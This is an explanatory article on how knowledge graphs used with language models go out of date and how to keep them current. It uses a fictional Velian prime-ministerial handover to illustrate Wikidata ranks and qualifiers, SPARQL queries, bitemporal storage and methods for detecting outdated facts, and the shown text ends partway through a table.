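# Keeping knowledge graphs current in systems that combine them with language models

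## What goes out of date when an office changes hands

A knowledge graph stores facts about identified people, places and things. Each fact is a triple that joins a subject to an object by a named relation, such as (Velia, head of government, Ana Silva). The subject and object are entities with their own identifiers, which keep two politicians with the same name distinct, and the relation comes from a fixed vocabulary. *EMERGE* (Zaporojets, Daza and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for updating graphs from text, writes the graph at time *t* as G_t = (V_t, R_t, T_t), where V_t is the set of entities, R_t the relation types, and T_t the triples that combine them. A snapshot is a copy of the graph at one moment, and it does not change when the world does. *EMERGE* gives the example of a graph of political offices, where answers go out of date whenever a politician changes post. A stale fact is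 a stored fact that is no longer true but that the system still presents as current.

A language model, the neural network behind a chatbot, stores facts differently from a graph. Training on a large body of text adjusts the model's billions of numerical weights, and it learns a good deal about who governs which country in the process. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because the weights are also known as parameters. Nobody can find the fact about Velia by reading the weights. Many systems therefore combine the two, using a graph to store facts that people can inspect and correct, and a model to understand the question and word the answer.

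The largest open graph is Wikidata, which volunteers have edited since 2012. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025) reports about 119 million entries and around 24,000 volunteers active in a given month. YAGO, which a team at Télécom Paris derives from Wikidata, is smaller and stricter. It has 39 million entities and 167 million facts, and its formal constraints keep the data clean enough for logical reasoning. It also changes less often. The YAGO team released version 4.5 in May 2023 and version 4.6 in July 2026, with some bug fixes in between, so if an office changed hands shortly after version 4.5 came out, YAGO could have listed the old holder for three years.

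Freebase is the extreme case. Google bought it in 2010 and switched off its programming interfaces on 2 May 2016 (Douglas, 2016, *So long and thanks for all the data!*). The last copy can still be downloaded, though Google describes it on its *Data Dumps* page as outdated and unmaintained. It still lists as heads of government the people who held office when editing stopped.

Surveys sort the ways of joining a graph to a language model by different criteria. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, go by technique: prompting, augmentation, training, or use by agents. Khan, Sun and Huang (2026), in *LLMs+Graphs*, go by what the graph contributes, which may be background facts, guidance for the steps of reasoning, or a check on the finished answer. For updating, what matters most is where the fact sits when the model uses it:

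- In graph retrieval, software fetches triples that bear on the question and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.
- With lookups during generation, the model queries the graph as it works, follows a relation, and uses the result to choose the next query.
- Verga, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Facts as Experts*, built a fact memory into the network itself, a table of encoded triples that the model searches while it computes an answer.
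- An agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, may build a memory graph of its own from conversations and observations.

No one else edits the agent's memory graph, so the agent has to keep it current itself. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) therefore treats updating as a stage of the memory lifecycle, alongside extraction, storage and retrieval.

### The handover in Velia

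Take a fictional republic, Velia. Ana Silva is its prime minister until 14 March 2026, when Ben Okoro succeeds her. A newspaper reports the handover on 16 March, and an editor enters it in the graph on 20 March. Silva remains the leader of her party. The system also applies two rules about the country's security council:

- The prime minister chairs the council and sits on it.
- Every party leader sits on it.

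No newspaper report could have corrected the graph until 16 March, two days after the change, and the graph still had Silva until 20 March. Database researchers distinguish valid time, the period when a fact holds in the world, from transaction time, the period when the system has it on record. *How Does Knowledge Evolve in Open Knowledge Graphs?* (Polleres, Pernisch and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to graphs. In Velia, transaction time starts six days after valid time.

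Under the two rules, Okoro gains the chair and a seat on the council, while Silva loses the chair but keeps her seat because she still leads a party. An update that removes everything Silva held as prime minister gets the council's membership wrong, and one that changes only the top office leaves her listed as chair. Real events also change some facts and leave others as they were. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, stores the answers from before the reform next to the new ones. It uses the units that the reform left unchanged as controls, on which a system that has merely learned to change its answers will fail.

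### Where the old prime minister survives

After 14 March, outdated information that Silva is premier can remain in at least six places in the system. For each place, the table gives a question and the wrong answer a user would see.

| Where the old fact sits | Question | Wrong answer | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The triple | 18 March: "Who is prime minister of Velia?" | Ana Silva | The graph has no newer value until 20 March. |
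| Derived facts | 21 March: "Who chairs the security council?" | Ana Silva | Software applied the rules before the update and stored the result. |
| Text indexes and summaries | 21 March: "Describe Velia's current government." | An account of the Silva cabinet | A summary from February is still the best match for the question. |
| Graph embeddings | 21 March: "Which politicians hold posts like that of Velia's neighbours' prime ministers?" | A list with Silva and without Okoro | The numbers that represent Silva date from her time in office. |
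| Model weights | 21 March: "Draft a letter to the prime minister of Velia." | A letter to Silva | The system skips the lookup, and the model falls back on its training. |
| Earlier answers in a conversation | 21 March, to a user who first asked on 18 March: "And which party does the prime minister lead?" | Silva's party | The answer of 18 March is still in the prompt. |

The editor's update to the graph on 20 March removes only the error in the first row. The other five can appear even after the graph is correct.

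Derived facts are conclusions that a system draws from stored facts by rule. Many systems compute them in advance to answer questions faster, and must then keep the stored conclusions up to date as well.

Text indexes are easy to overlook because they are often mistaken for the graph itself. Wikimedia Deutschland's project turns Wikidata's statements into vectors, lists of numbers that let software find entries by similarity of meaning. In Stack Overflow's *Even GenAI uses Wikipedia as a source* (2026), Philippe Saadé, who manages the project, explained that the team had to work through a data dump and turn each item into text before computing its vector. The project advertises the result as "always up to date" because volunteers edit Wikidata daily, but the index is a second copy, and an edit reaches its users only after someone repeats the conversion for that item.

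Summaries have the same weakness, but worse, because one outdated fact can affect a whole paragraph. Some tools also have no defined way to remove information. LightRAG, for instance, links descriptions of entities to their source passages, and new documents can extend its index. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, point out that replacement and deletion would need their own rules. If the newspaper of 16 March is added to such an index, the index will contain Okoro as well as Silva.

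The effect of outdated passages on language models is by now fairly well measured. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed, and looked only at questions that a model answered correctly without any document. They then gave the model a genuine but superseded document. With no instruction to trust it, the document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama models and 37% of those from Qwen models. When given matching up-to-date documents, the models followed them in 97 to 100% of trials, so they could use retrieved text, but they sometimes used it even when it no longer applied. The cases came from medicine, law, software and platform policy rather than politics, and the Llama and Qwen models date from 2024. A newer model, GPT-5.5, was no safer. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical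 answers it had got right.

A graph embedding represents each entity as a list of numbers computed from the triples around it, so that entities in similar positions get similar numbers. Because no single number in Silva's list stands for the premiership, an editor can't correct the list by hand and has to recompute it.

There is direct evidence that a model's weights can be out of date on this kind of fact. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) used dated Wikidata histories of officeholders, coaches, chairs and owners to put 3,511 questions to six models. Llama-2, with a training cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania for 2024, when Josh Shapiro held the post. The weights may also contain the current answer. *ViAdminShift* cites earlier work in which models often picked the current answer from a list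 of options but gave the outdated one in open-ended responses.

A language model with access to a graph can still answer from its weights. Liu and colleagues note that Think-on-Graph, a system that explores a graph step by step, can fall back on the knowledge in the model's weights when it reaches its search limit. A user who asks for a letter to Velia's prime minister may have no way to tell whether the name came from the graph or the weights.

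Earlier answers cause errors when a system reuses them after the facts have changed. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a facility changes operator. The system retrieves the new operator correctly, but a plan saved earlier still names the old one, so a notification goes to the wrong company. An agent acting for a Velian ministry could similarly retrieve Okoro's name on 21 March but send the council papers to Silva, because it had filled in the address on 18 March.

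### Stale, wrong, missing and past

A stale fact is easy to confuse with other faults, which need different repairs, and with correct statements.

Suppose the graph listed Velia's finance minister as head of government, an office the minister had never held. That triple was false when someone entered it, so an editor should withdraw it for every date, whereas Silva's triple needs an end date and a successor. Elbadry and colleagues found signs of this difference inside language models. They compared wrong answers that named a holder from before the model's training cutoff with wrong answers that matched no recorded holder. A simple classifier, given only the model's internal activations, separated the two groups with an average score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some labels may be wrong, since a gap in Wikidata's history can make a real former coach look invented.

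A missing fact is one the graph never had. Between 14 and 20 March, the triple for Okoro is missing while the triple for Silva is stale, and the two faults often occur together like this. A stale triple gives the user a confident wrong name, while a missing one gives an empty result, which a carelessly built system may report as a "no". Public graphs are incomplete, so not finding Okoro among the heads of government doesn't prove that he isn't one. Liu and colleagues add that an empty result can come from a badly formed query or be the correct answer.

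A dated statement such as "Ana Silva was prime minister on 1 March 2026" remains true whatever happens afterwards, and someone studying a decision the council took that week needs it. Overwriting Silva's name with Okoro's is therefore a poor repair, because it updates the current fact by destroying the historical one. Zaporojets and colleagues marked expired triples in their benchmark as deprecated instead of removing them, reasoning that the facts had expired rather than become false. A deletion request, for example on privacy grounds, is a separate matter because it concerns whether the system should keep the record at all.

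### Why an explicit store was expected to make this easy

The case for an explicit store is that its facts are easier to inspect and update than those in a model's weights. Verga and colleagues argued in 2020 that facts memorised in training were likely to go stale. They also considered them opaque, because when a model answers correctly, an observer can't readily tell whether it reasoned, exploited a statistical quirk of the test, or repeated a memorised line. A triple is stored separately in a known place, so an editor can read or change it without retraining the model or altering other triples. Editors can also add trusted facts before any text mentions them, such as the details of an unreleased product. The model built by Verga and colleagues could use edited facts, though it did less well when a new fact contradicted what its weights already held.

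Correcting one triple is far easier than correcting a neural network, but this argument assumes that somebody knows which triple to correct and that everything depending on it will be updated too.

The difficulty on 16 March is changing the record. Software that extracts facts from text can turn the newspaper report into the true triple (Velia, head of government, Ben Okoro). Zaporojets and colleagues list what must still be decided, which is whether the triple can go straight into the graph, whether it replaces one already there, and whether the graph has an entry for Ben Okoro or someone must create it. None of the twelve extraction systems in their comparison identifies the triples that a new passage has put out of date, and a system that only adds triples would leave Velia with two prime ministers in the graph.

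Updating the conclusions that rest on the record is a separate task, which can start once the record is corrected on 20 March. The new triple contains nothing about the security council. To work out the council's new membership, the system has to find the conclusions that depended on Silva being prime minister, remove her as chair, and recognize that she keeps her seat because she also holds it as party leader. A language model with the new triple in its prompt has to do the same reasoning in plain language, and its weights and earlier answers may still reflect Silva's premiership.

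## Recording when a fact was true

The editor who opens Velia's entry on 20 March can record the handover in one of four ways, depending on how the graph treats time.

The simplest method is to overwrite the old fact. Okoro's name replaces Silva's, the graph stays the same size, and queries need no date conditions. This is enough for a system that only answers questions about the present, but it loses the history.

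Dated snapshots preserve the past by copying the whole graph at intervals. If Velia's system saves a copy every Sunday, the copy of 15 March lists Silva and the copy of 22 March lists Okoro. Each copy records what the graph contained that day, which may differ from what was true. Silva, for example, had left office the day before the 15 March copy. Full copies also waste space when only a few triples change between them, so many archives store occasional full copies and only the changes in between. The software then has to replay those changes to rebuild a version. BEAR, a benchmark from WU Vienna for comparing such archives, includes a collection of 58 weekly snapshots. Querying across copies is also awkward because, according to *Evaluating Query and Storage Strategies for RDF Archives*, SPARQL, the standard query language for these graphs, has no built-in way to ask whether an entity has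 changed.

A graph can instead attach start and end dates to each fact, which records its valid time. A bare triple has no room for these dates. As Polleres and colleagues explain, designers either insert an extra node that stands for the statement or use a graph format whose links can have properties of their own. With the extra node, one triple becomes three when Okoro takes office: Velia to the statement, the statement to Okoro, and the statement to its start date. A fourth triple records the end date once he leaves. The added work is a bigger burden than the added triples, because somebody has to find both dates and every query has to check them.

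The most complete design also records transaction time, the period during which the database held the fact. Each fact then has two intervals, and no edit erases anything. However, the store grows with every correction, a query may need two dates, and erasing a record when the law requires it takes special handling.

Here is what each design can answer on 23 March:

| Design | Who was prime minister on 1 March? | Who was prime minister on 17 March? | Whom did the system list on 17 March? |
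|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | No record | No record | No record |
| Weekly snapshots | Silva | Silva (wrong) | Silva |
| Start and end dates | Silva | Okoro | No record |
| Both time axes | Silva | Okoro | Silva |

The snapshots get the last question right only because nobody edited the entry between Sunday the 15th and Tuesday the 17th.

### Wikidata's dates and ranks

Wikidata attaches dates to statements through qualifiers. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026) write these in square brackets after the triple, so that a statement about a marriage also shows when it began, when it ended and why. In the same notation, a complete entry for Velia would contain:

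- (Velia, head of government, Ana Silva) [start time: 1 June 2023, end time: 14 March 2026, replaced by: Ben Okoro]
- (Velia, head of government, Ben Okoro) [start time: 14 March 2026, replaces: Ana Silva]

The "replaced by" qualifier helps a reader follow the succession, but it doesn't remove Silva from the results of a query.

Each statement also has a rank, which editors set separately from the dates. Under the rules in Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, every statement starts at normal rank, and editors raise the most current one to preferred. In a city's list of mayors, for instance, the sitting mayor gets preferred rank. Deprecated rank is for claims that were never correct, such as the Earth being the centre of the cosmos. A former officeholder doesn't belong there. When a term ends through retirement or an election, Wikidata's *Help:Deprecation* tells editors to add an end time and leave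 the statement undeprecated. (Zaporojets and colleagues used "deprecated" more loosely in their benchmark, for triples that had merely expired.)

Many queries take a shortcut that returns only what Wikidata calls "truthy" statements. MediaWiki's *Wikibase/Indexing/RDF Dump Format*, the technical documentation, defines these by rank alone. If a property has any preferred statements, the shortcut returns those and nothing else; otherwise it returns every statement of normal rank. It ignores qualifiers, so an end date has no effect on the result. With `wd:Velia` standing in for the country's identifier and `P6` for "head of government", the short query is:

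```
SELECT ?pm WHERE { wd:Velia wdt:P6 ?pm . }
```

Suppose a careful editor gave Silva preferred rank in 2023. On 20 March 2026 another editor adds Okoro with his start date, gives Silva an end date, and leaves the ranks unchanged. The short query now returns only Silva. If nobody had given her preferred rank, it would return Silva, Okoro and every earlier prime minister in the entry.

A query that reads the dates avoids this:

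```
SELECT ?pm WHERE {
  wd:Velia p:P6 ?term .
  ?term ps:P6 ?pm ; pq:P580 ?start ; wikibase:rank ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?term pq:P582 ?end }
  FILTER (?rank != wikibase:DeprecatedRank)
  FILTER (?start <= "2026-03-21T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
  FILTER (!BOUND(?end) || ?end > "2026-03-21T00:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime)
}
```

It goes to the full statement (`p:`), reads the name (`ps:`) and the start and end times (`pq:P580` and `pq:P582`), and keeps anyone whose term covers 21 March. It returns Okoro, but only if somebody has entered Silva's end date. The two queries depend on different pieces of upkeep:

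| What the editor did besides adding Okoro | Short query | Dated query |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Silva an end date and moved preferred rank to Okoro | Okoro | Okoro |
| Gave Silva an end date only | Silva | Okoro |
| Moved preferred rank only | Okoro | Silva and Okoro |
| Nothing | Silva | Silva and Okoro |

Editors forget both ranks and dates. Wikidata's *Help:Property constraints portal/Single best value* uses a query for the current mayor of Berlin as its example, and describes the most likely fault as several values at normal rank with none preferred. When a mayor changes, an editor has to change two ranks by hand. One user noted this in *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, on Wikimedia's bug tracker, Phabricator, after promoting a new mayor of Washington, D.C. and demoting the old one. Another Phabricator user complained that most new editors don't notice ranks at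 all. Too few people are available to add dates. OpenSanctions' *Wikidata contains many gaps in its political data* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to find details such as position dates in Wikipedia articles, so that volunteers can check and add them.

Developers who download the data can lose the dates. Wikimedia's *RDF binding* lists a "truthy" export, which omits deprecated statements and also omits normal-rank statements when a preferred one exists. Truthy statements have no qualifiers, so a retrieval system built on that file can't run the dated query. Bare triples are even less useful when a query starts from the politician, because Wikidata defines *position held (P39)* to cover both current and former holders. A language model given (Ana Silva, position held, Prime Minister of Velia) in its prompt can't determine from that triple whether she is the current prime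 minister or a former one.

### Terms of office that don't fit two dates

Sources are often vague about when somebody took office. If a biography gives only "2026" for the handover, Wikidata stores the date as 1 January 2026 with a code for year precision. The dated query compares only the timestamp, not the precision code, so for 1 February it would return Okoro six weeks before he took office. Such placeholders are common. According to Wikidata's *Help:Dates*, Wikidata had 23,879 birth dates on 1 January and 10,999 on 2 January in February 2022. Some of the 1 January dates are correct, but other databases also write a bare year that way, and the false day is kept when their data is imported. Editors can narrow a vague date with "earliest date" and "latest date" qualifiers or mark it as approximate. Wikidata can't record the time of day, so a handover at noon puts both leaders in office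 on the same date.

A missing end date is ambiguous in a different way. In Wikidata, an end time of "unknown value" means that the person has left but nobody knows when, and "no value" means that the person is still there. If the end time is missing altogether, nobody has recorded either, and the dated query treats the person as still in office. In general date notation, `2015-06-14/` means a period whose end is unknown, although it looks like one that is still running (Datafix 2020).

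OpenSanctions, which compiles records of politicians for background checks, treats a person without an end date as current only if the source reliably lists serving officials and no one else, according to its *How we represent political office-holders*. The EU's register of members of parliament meets this standard, according to *Using PEP data*. People without an end date from other sources get the status "unknown", which can last for 40 years after they took the post. GDELT Cloud, a news-data service, is stricter about start dates. It leaves undated officeholders out of any query about a past day and reports how many it left out, so the user knows that the list is incomplete.

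Editors have to record a vacancy as its own statement. If Silva had resigned with no successor, an editor could enter "no value" as head of government, with a start date and preferred rank. The short query would then return nothing, just as it does when Wikidata has no information. To distinguish the two cases, the query has to test for a separate marker that the export attaches to "no value" statements.

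Some offices have more than one holder at a time, so a new name does not always replace an old one. San Marino has two heads of state, the captains regent, and software that allowed only one holder per office would mark one as a former holder whenever it added the other. Wikidata permits several preferred values at once, so both can appear as current.

One way to record acting officeholders is to treat the acting role as a separate position, as OpenSanctions' *Statements* does with "Acting President of South Korea". This keeps acting presidents out of the list of presidents, but a query for the president returns nobody for periods when only an acting president was in office. Recording the stand-in under the ordinary office with a qualifier avoids this gap, but any query that ignores qualifiers will return the stand-in as a full president.

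A politician who holds the same office twice needs a separate statement for each term. If Silva won the premiership again in 2030 and an editor added the new dates to her old statement, it would have two start times and one end time, with no way to tell which start time the end time belonged to. EveryPolitician's *Methodology* describes a data model with separate records for the person, the position and each "occupancy", with the dates on the occupancy. Polleres and colleagues handle Picasso's *Guernica* the same way, giving its exhibitions in Paris, New York and Madrid separate entries with their own dates.

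### The handover on two axes

All of these dates are valid time. Wikidata records transaction time in each entry's edit history, but Polleres and colleagues point out that the graph itself does not include the times of individual edits. To find out whom Wikidata listed on 17 March, someone has to look up that day's version in the page history.

A two-axis store can answer the question with a query. Zhang (2026), in *TGMS*, a description of a graph store for language-model agents, writes G(*t*, *tt*) for the facts whose valid interval contains the date *t* and whose transaction interval contains the date *tt*. Each interval includes its first moment and excludes its last, so 14 March belongs to Okoro alone. After the edit of 20 March, Velia's premiership takes up three rows:

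| Row | Prime minister | In office from | In office until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silva | 1 June 2023 | open | 3 June 2023 | 20 March 2026 |
| B | Silva | 1 June 2023 | 14 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 | open |
| C | Okoro | 14 March 2026 | open | 20 March 2026 | open |

If someone asks on 21 March, "Who was prime minister on 17 March?", the query sets *t* to 17 March and *tt* to 21 March. Row A is no longer on record and row B ended on the 14th, so the answer is Okoro. If they ask, "Whom did the system list as prime minister on 17 March?", the query sets both dates to 17 March. Only row A matches, so the answer is Silva. Someone investigating why a letter went to Silva that day needs the second answer.

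Now suppose the editor had entered the newspaper's publication date, 16 March, as the day of the handover, and a colleague spotted the slip on 25 March. Row A stays as it was. The rest becomes:

| Row | Prime minister | In office from | In office until | On record from | On record until |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Silva | 1 June 2023 | 16 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| C | Okoro | 16 March 2026 | open | 20 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
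| D | Silva | 1 June 2023 | 14 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | open |
| E | Okoro | 14 March 2026 | open | 25 March 2026 | open |

If a clerk rejected a decree on 22 March because Okoro had signed it on 15 March, rows B and C show that the clerk followed the record, but rows D and E show that the decree was valid.

The edit on 25 March changed only the record, since nothing had happened in Velia that day. Software that uses the same operation for corrections and real changes will get one of them wrong. For example, somebody had wrongly listed the finance minister as head of government. If the software treats the correction as a handover, it adds an end date, and the minister wrongly appears in Velia's list of former prime ministers. If it treats a real handover as a correction, it withdraws Silva's premiership for every date, including those when Silva was in office. Logicians call recording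 a change in the world an update and correcting an error a revision. The distinction also applies to derived facts, which are discussed later.

Wikidata's editors make the same distinction by adding an end time when a fact changes and giving a statement deprecated rank when it was wrong. Balzac's entry, for example, has two dates of death, and the less credible one is deprecated as an incorrect value. Rank applies to a whole statement, so when only a qualifier is wrong, as with Okoro's start date, an editor would normally overwrite it, leaving the old date only in the page history. Whether something counts as a change or an error can also depend on a court ruling. Wikidata lists "election result invalidated" as a reason for deprecation, even though the winner may have sat in parliament before the ruling.

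### Two-axis stores for language-model agents

TGMS has a separate command for each case. `assert` records a new fact, `retract` ends a fact's valid time because the world changed, and `correct` ends the transaction time of a mistaken version and stores its replacement. In Zhang's example, a link has weight 1 from time 0 to 100, and a correction changes the weight to 2 from 40 to 60. The store closes the original version but keeps it, and adds three new ones for the stretches before, during and after the corrected period, making four rows in total.

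A query about the record as it stood on 17 March has to return row A without its closing date of 20 March, because on 17 March nobody knew that the row would close. Zhang used randomly generated edits to check that answers about a past record stay byte-for-byte identical after later corrections.

`assert` also removes any overlapping version of the same fact, but the designer decides what counts as the same fact. If the graph stores Silva's and Okoro's premierships as separate links, adding one leaves the other in place, and the graph lists two prime ministers for Velia until somebody retracts one.

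Speed seems manageable at moderate scale. With ten million stored versions (2.6 GB), fetching everything within two links of an entity as of a given date took about 0.27 seconds. Wikidata would need far more versions.

In TGMS, the language model works without seeing the graph. It writes a plan of calls to thirteen fixed operations, each of which accepts a transaction date, and then puts the result into words. Zhang tested this on 94 questions about a log of messages between college students, using a compressed 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024. Thirteen of the questions concerned facts that Zhang had deliberately corrected. Seven of these asked for the value on record before the correction, and six asked for the current one. Over three runs, TGMS answered 90% of the thirteen correctly. Searching for similar text passages answered 15% correctly, and the other two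 systems, which gave the model either the latest links or a database to query, answered none correctly.

The comparison is lopsided, as Zhang acknowledges, because the rivals did not store the earlier values and so could not answer the seven questions about them. Their failures on the six questions about current values are more informative, since their data included the corrected values. Across all 94 questions, TGMS scored only 41%, compared with 15% for the best rival. Zhang also designed the questions alongside the operations, so the operations might be less suited to questions from real users.

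Even when the store held the history, the model didn't always find it. In a separate single run on other hardware, the correction score rose from 38% with a 7-billion-parameter model to 77% with 14 billion and 100% with 32 billion, then fell to 31% with a compressed 72-billion one. There were only thirteen questions, so each answer was worth almost eight points, and the last result may reflect the compression. Still, the store was the same every time, so the difference lay in how well each model planned its queries. A checker that compares each answer with the query results can help when a model gives a value from the current record instead of the past one. When Zhang substituted 60 such values, the checker caught all of them.

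*Less Context, More Accuracy* (Wang, 2026) describes Engram, a system that applies both time axes to an agent's memory of conversations, as the older system Graphiti does. Engram gives each fact four timestamps. `valid_at` and `invalid_at` mark when the fact was true in the world, while `created_at` and `expired_at` mark when the system's record of it was current. In Wang's example, a user who worked at Tencent now works at Moonshot AI. Engram sets the end of the Tencent fact to the start of the new one and adds a pointer from the new fact to the one it replaces. In clear cases, it does this without calling a language model.

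Corrections are less well covered. A user might say "I never worked at Tencent, you misheard", and `expired_at` could record that. But the conflict procedure Wang describes sets only `invalid_at`, so the graph would still show that the user once worked at Tencent. The filter for past dates also takes only one time, which Wang defines as "what we believed was true at time T". For 17 March in Velia, that wording could mean either Silva or Okoro.

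Wang tested Engram on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. Engram answered 83.6% correctly from about 9,600 tokens of retrieved material, while the same model given the full history of about 79,000 tokens got 73.2%. Engram scored 87.5% on questions about facts that had changed and 81.1% on questions about time, but Wang gives no matching figures for the full-history baseline. Adding Engram's extracted facts to the full history raised the score to 83.4%, so the facts help. Wang didn't test a version without the dates, so their contribution is unknown. LongMemEval also has no category for what the memory contained before a correction, so it doesn't test the transaction-time stamps.

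## Finding the facts that need rechecking

Dates and ranks are useful only after someone notices that a fact has changed, such as Velia having a new prime minister. Wikidata has about 5,000 entries for every volunteer active in a given month, so volunteers can't reread them all. Editors and programs have to choose which facts to check and how often.

### How far behind public graphs are

Velia's graph recorded the handover six days late. In real graphs, such a lag is easiest to measure when the graph copies a single source. DBpedia, for example, takes its facts from the infoboxes of Wikipedia articles. Rula, Panziera and colleagues, in *Capturing the Currency of DBpedia Descriptions and Get Insight into their Validity*, gave each DBpedia entry two scores between 0 and 1:

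- Age score = 1 − (time since the entry last changed ÷ time since a fixed starting date)
- Delay score = 1 − (time by which the entry trails its Wikipedia page ÷ time since the same starting date)

They then compared DBpedia's entries for 300 footballers with Wikipedia. The delay score had a rank correlation of 0.86 with completeness (the share of Wikipedia's facts that DBpedia had right) and 0.56 with accuracy (the share of DBpedia's facts that matched). The age score's correlations were only 0.23 and −0.07. An entry that nobody has edited for years may still be correct, so the date of the last edit is a poor guide to what needs checking. However, the comparison assumed Wikipedia was right, so a stale infobox counted as correct.

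Wikidata has no single source to compare it with. Apple's *Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reported that Wikidata was on average 69 days behind Wikipedia for facts that people ask a virtual assistant about, such as heights and ages, but nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how long it takes to record a new officeholder. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Event-Driven Changes in Wikidata Entities* (Vandák and Anjomshoaa, 2024) cites a literature survey that lists the timing of changes among the less-researched aspects of Wikidata's quality. Studies of its political data have looked at missing data instead. *Representation of political data in Wikidata* (Kosarszky, 2020) found a chairperson for only 12.9% of 19,198 political parties, but that figure doesn't show how many of those chairpersons had already left.

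Gader and Algergawy (2025) come closest to a direct measurement in *AutoVU-KG*, where they sampled Wikidata to test an updating tool. They found outdated names for 46% of 339 company chief executives, 52% of 25 central bank governors and 62% of 325 leaders of international organisations. These are shares at one moment, so we can't tell from them whether a typical outdated name had been out of date for a week or five years. Entries for heads of government attract more editors and are probably more up to date.

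Data also changes at uneven rates. Polleres and colleagues describe a study that followed 86,696 documents of linked data on the web for 29 weeks. About 62% never changed, 23% changed very rarely and 8% changed very often, with few in between. Checking every fact equally often would therefore waste most of the effort.

The number of edits to an entry is a poor guide to whether it needs rechecking, because most edits don't record a change in the world. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) classified the 27 changes made to the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's Wikidata properties in 2018. Two recorded new events, such as his move to Juventus. Ten added facts that were already true, such as his father's name, and fifteen were corrections, including a change of height from 185 to 185.4 cm. In a sample of 200 changes to Premier League players' entries in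 2020, only 9% reflected a change in the world.

### Predicting which facts will change

A program can look for three signs that a fact needs rechecking: facts of its type change often, something relevant has happened in the world, or the graph contradicts itself.

The simplest sign that a fact may need rechecking is its type, since a head of government changes and a birthplace doesn't. To find changeable properties automatically, Shrinivasan and Razniewski counted how many values each entity had for a property, and treated the property as changeable if entities commonly had more than one. For politicians, this found every property they had labelled changeable by hand, and 82% of the properties it picked were right. Counting past edits found only a quarter of the changeable properties for politicians and none for footballers. They tested only about fifteen properties per group, but the gap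 between the two methods is large.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained a model to predict how long an individual fact will last. The model reads a sentence such as "Ana Silva is prime minister of Velia", followed by the word "lasting" and two blanks, and fills the blanks with an estimated duration. It learned from the lengths of past Wikidata facts and from durations mentioned in news articles. On 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine, 65% of its estimates fell within three years of the true duration, compared with 11% when always guessing the average duration.

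Three years is a generous margin for an office that changes hands every four years. The average error was also above eight years, compared with 10.6 for the simple guess. Even so, the estimates helped a question-answering system decide when to look something up. The system first answered from memory and searched an updated copy of Wikipedia only if the answer had at least a 50% chance of having changed. It searched for 46% of the questions and got 20.5% of all questions right, compared with 19.6% when it always searched and 17.4% when it never did. Its lead over always searching amounts to about three questions, so the main benefit was needing fewer than half as many searches.

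Zhang and Choi's system doesn't use a fact's start date. With an estimate of four years, it would treat Silva's premiership the same in her first month as in her last. Even if the system used her start date, 1 June 2023, the estimated end of her term would be June 2027, more than a year after she left, because an estimate of typical duration can't account for an early departure.

Shrinivasan and Razniewski tried to identify the particular people whose facts had changed. They trained simple classifiers to decide whether a property had changed between 2017 and 2020, using equal numbers of changed and unchanged cases. The best clue was the wording of the person's Wikipedia article. For politicians' positions, words such as "elected" and "office" pointed to a change. The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged changes that were real with the share of real changes that were flagged, was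 0.73 for politicians' positions, 0.83 for footballers' teams and 0.64 for football clubs' head coaches. But the articles came from the end of the three years, and many would already have mentioned the change. The classifiers were therefore largely detecting changes that were in Wikipedia but might be missing from Wikidata, which is useful for maintenance but doesn't predict future changes.

### Watching for events and contradictions

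The newspaper report of 16 March is a much stronger sign than any estimate of tenure, because it names both the office and its new holder. But most news about a politician reports no change of office. In *Outdated Fact Detection in Knowledge Bases*, Hao, Chai and colleagues (2020) tested a method that treats entities in the news, and those linked to them, as likely to be outdated. If an article mentioned that Barack Obama lived in Washington, the method also flagged facts about the city of Washington. At most 60% of the facts it flagged were outdated. Hao and colleagues had to simulate part of the method because they couldn't easily recover Wikipedia pages from 2009 and 2010, so the original method might have done somewhat better.

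Their own system combines a classifier with human checkers. The classifier ranks facts by how likely they are to be outdated, people check the most promising ones, and logical rules extend the answers to other facts. In Velia, one rule says that the prime minister chairs the security council. If a person confirms that Silva no longer chairs it, the system can infer that she is no longer prime minister, and the next question can be about an unrelated fact. A rule with two conditions gives a weaker conclusion. If Stephen Curry and Kevin Durant are no longer teammates, at least one of them has changed teams, but it is unclear which, so the system only raises the probability that each has moved.

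More than 90% of the facts that this system reported as outdated really were, but the figure is high partly because people had confirmed many of them before they were counted. The more useful result is that, after 3,000 questions to human checkers, the system had found more outdated facts than the news method, because the news mentions only a small part of what a graph contains. The international press would not report a change of mayor in a small Velian town, for example.

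Wikipedia edits have broader coverage, but a program has to read them. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found almost no relation between how actively people edited an article and whether the facts about its subject had changed. Vandák and Anjomshoaa gave a language model a Wikidata change and a list of events, and asked it which event had caused the change. The model correctly linked a new statement about Donald Trump to a whistleblower's complaint about his phone call with Ukraine's president. The method worked less well for obscure people, though, and many events in their database had no precise date. They gave worked examples but no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how far a system could rely on such matching.

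Contradictions inside the graph are cheaper to find, because a query can look for them without any outside source. Four are useful for political offices:

| Contradiction | What the query looks for | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Two current holders | An office for one person with two holders and no end dates | An editor is halfway through recording the handover |
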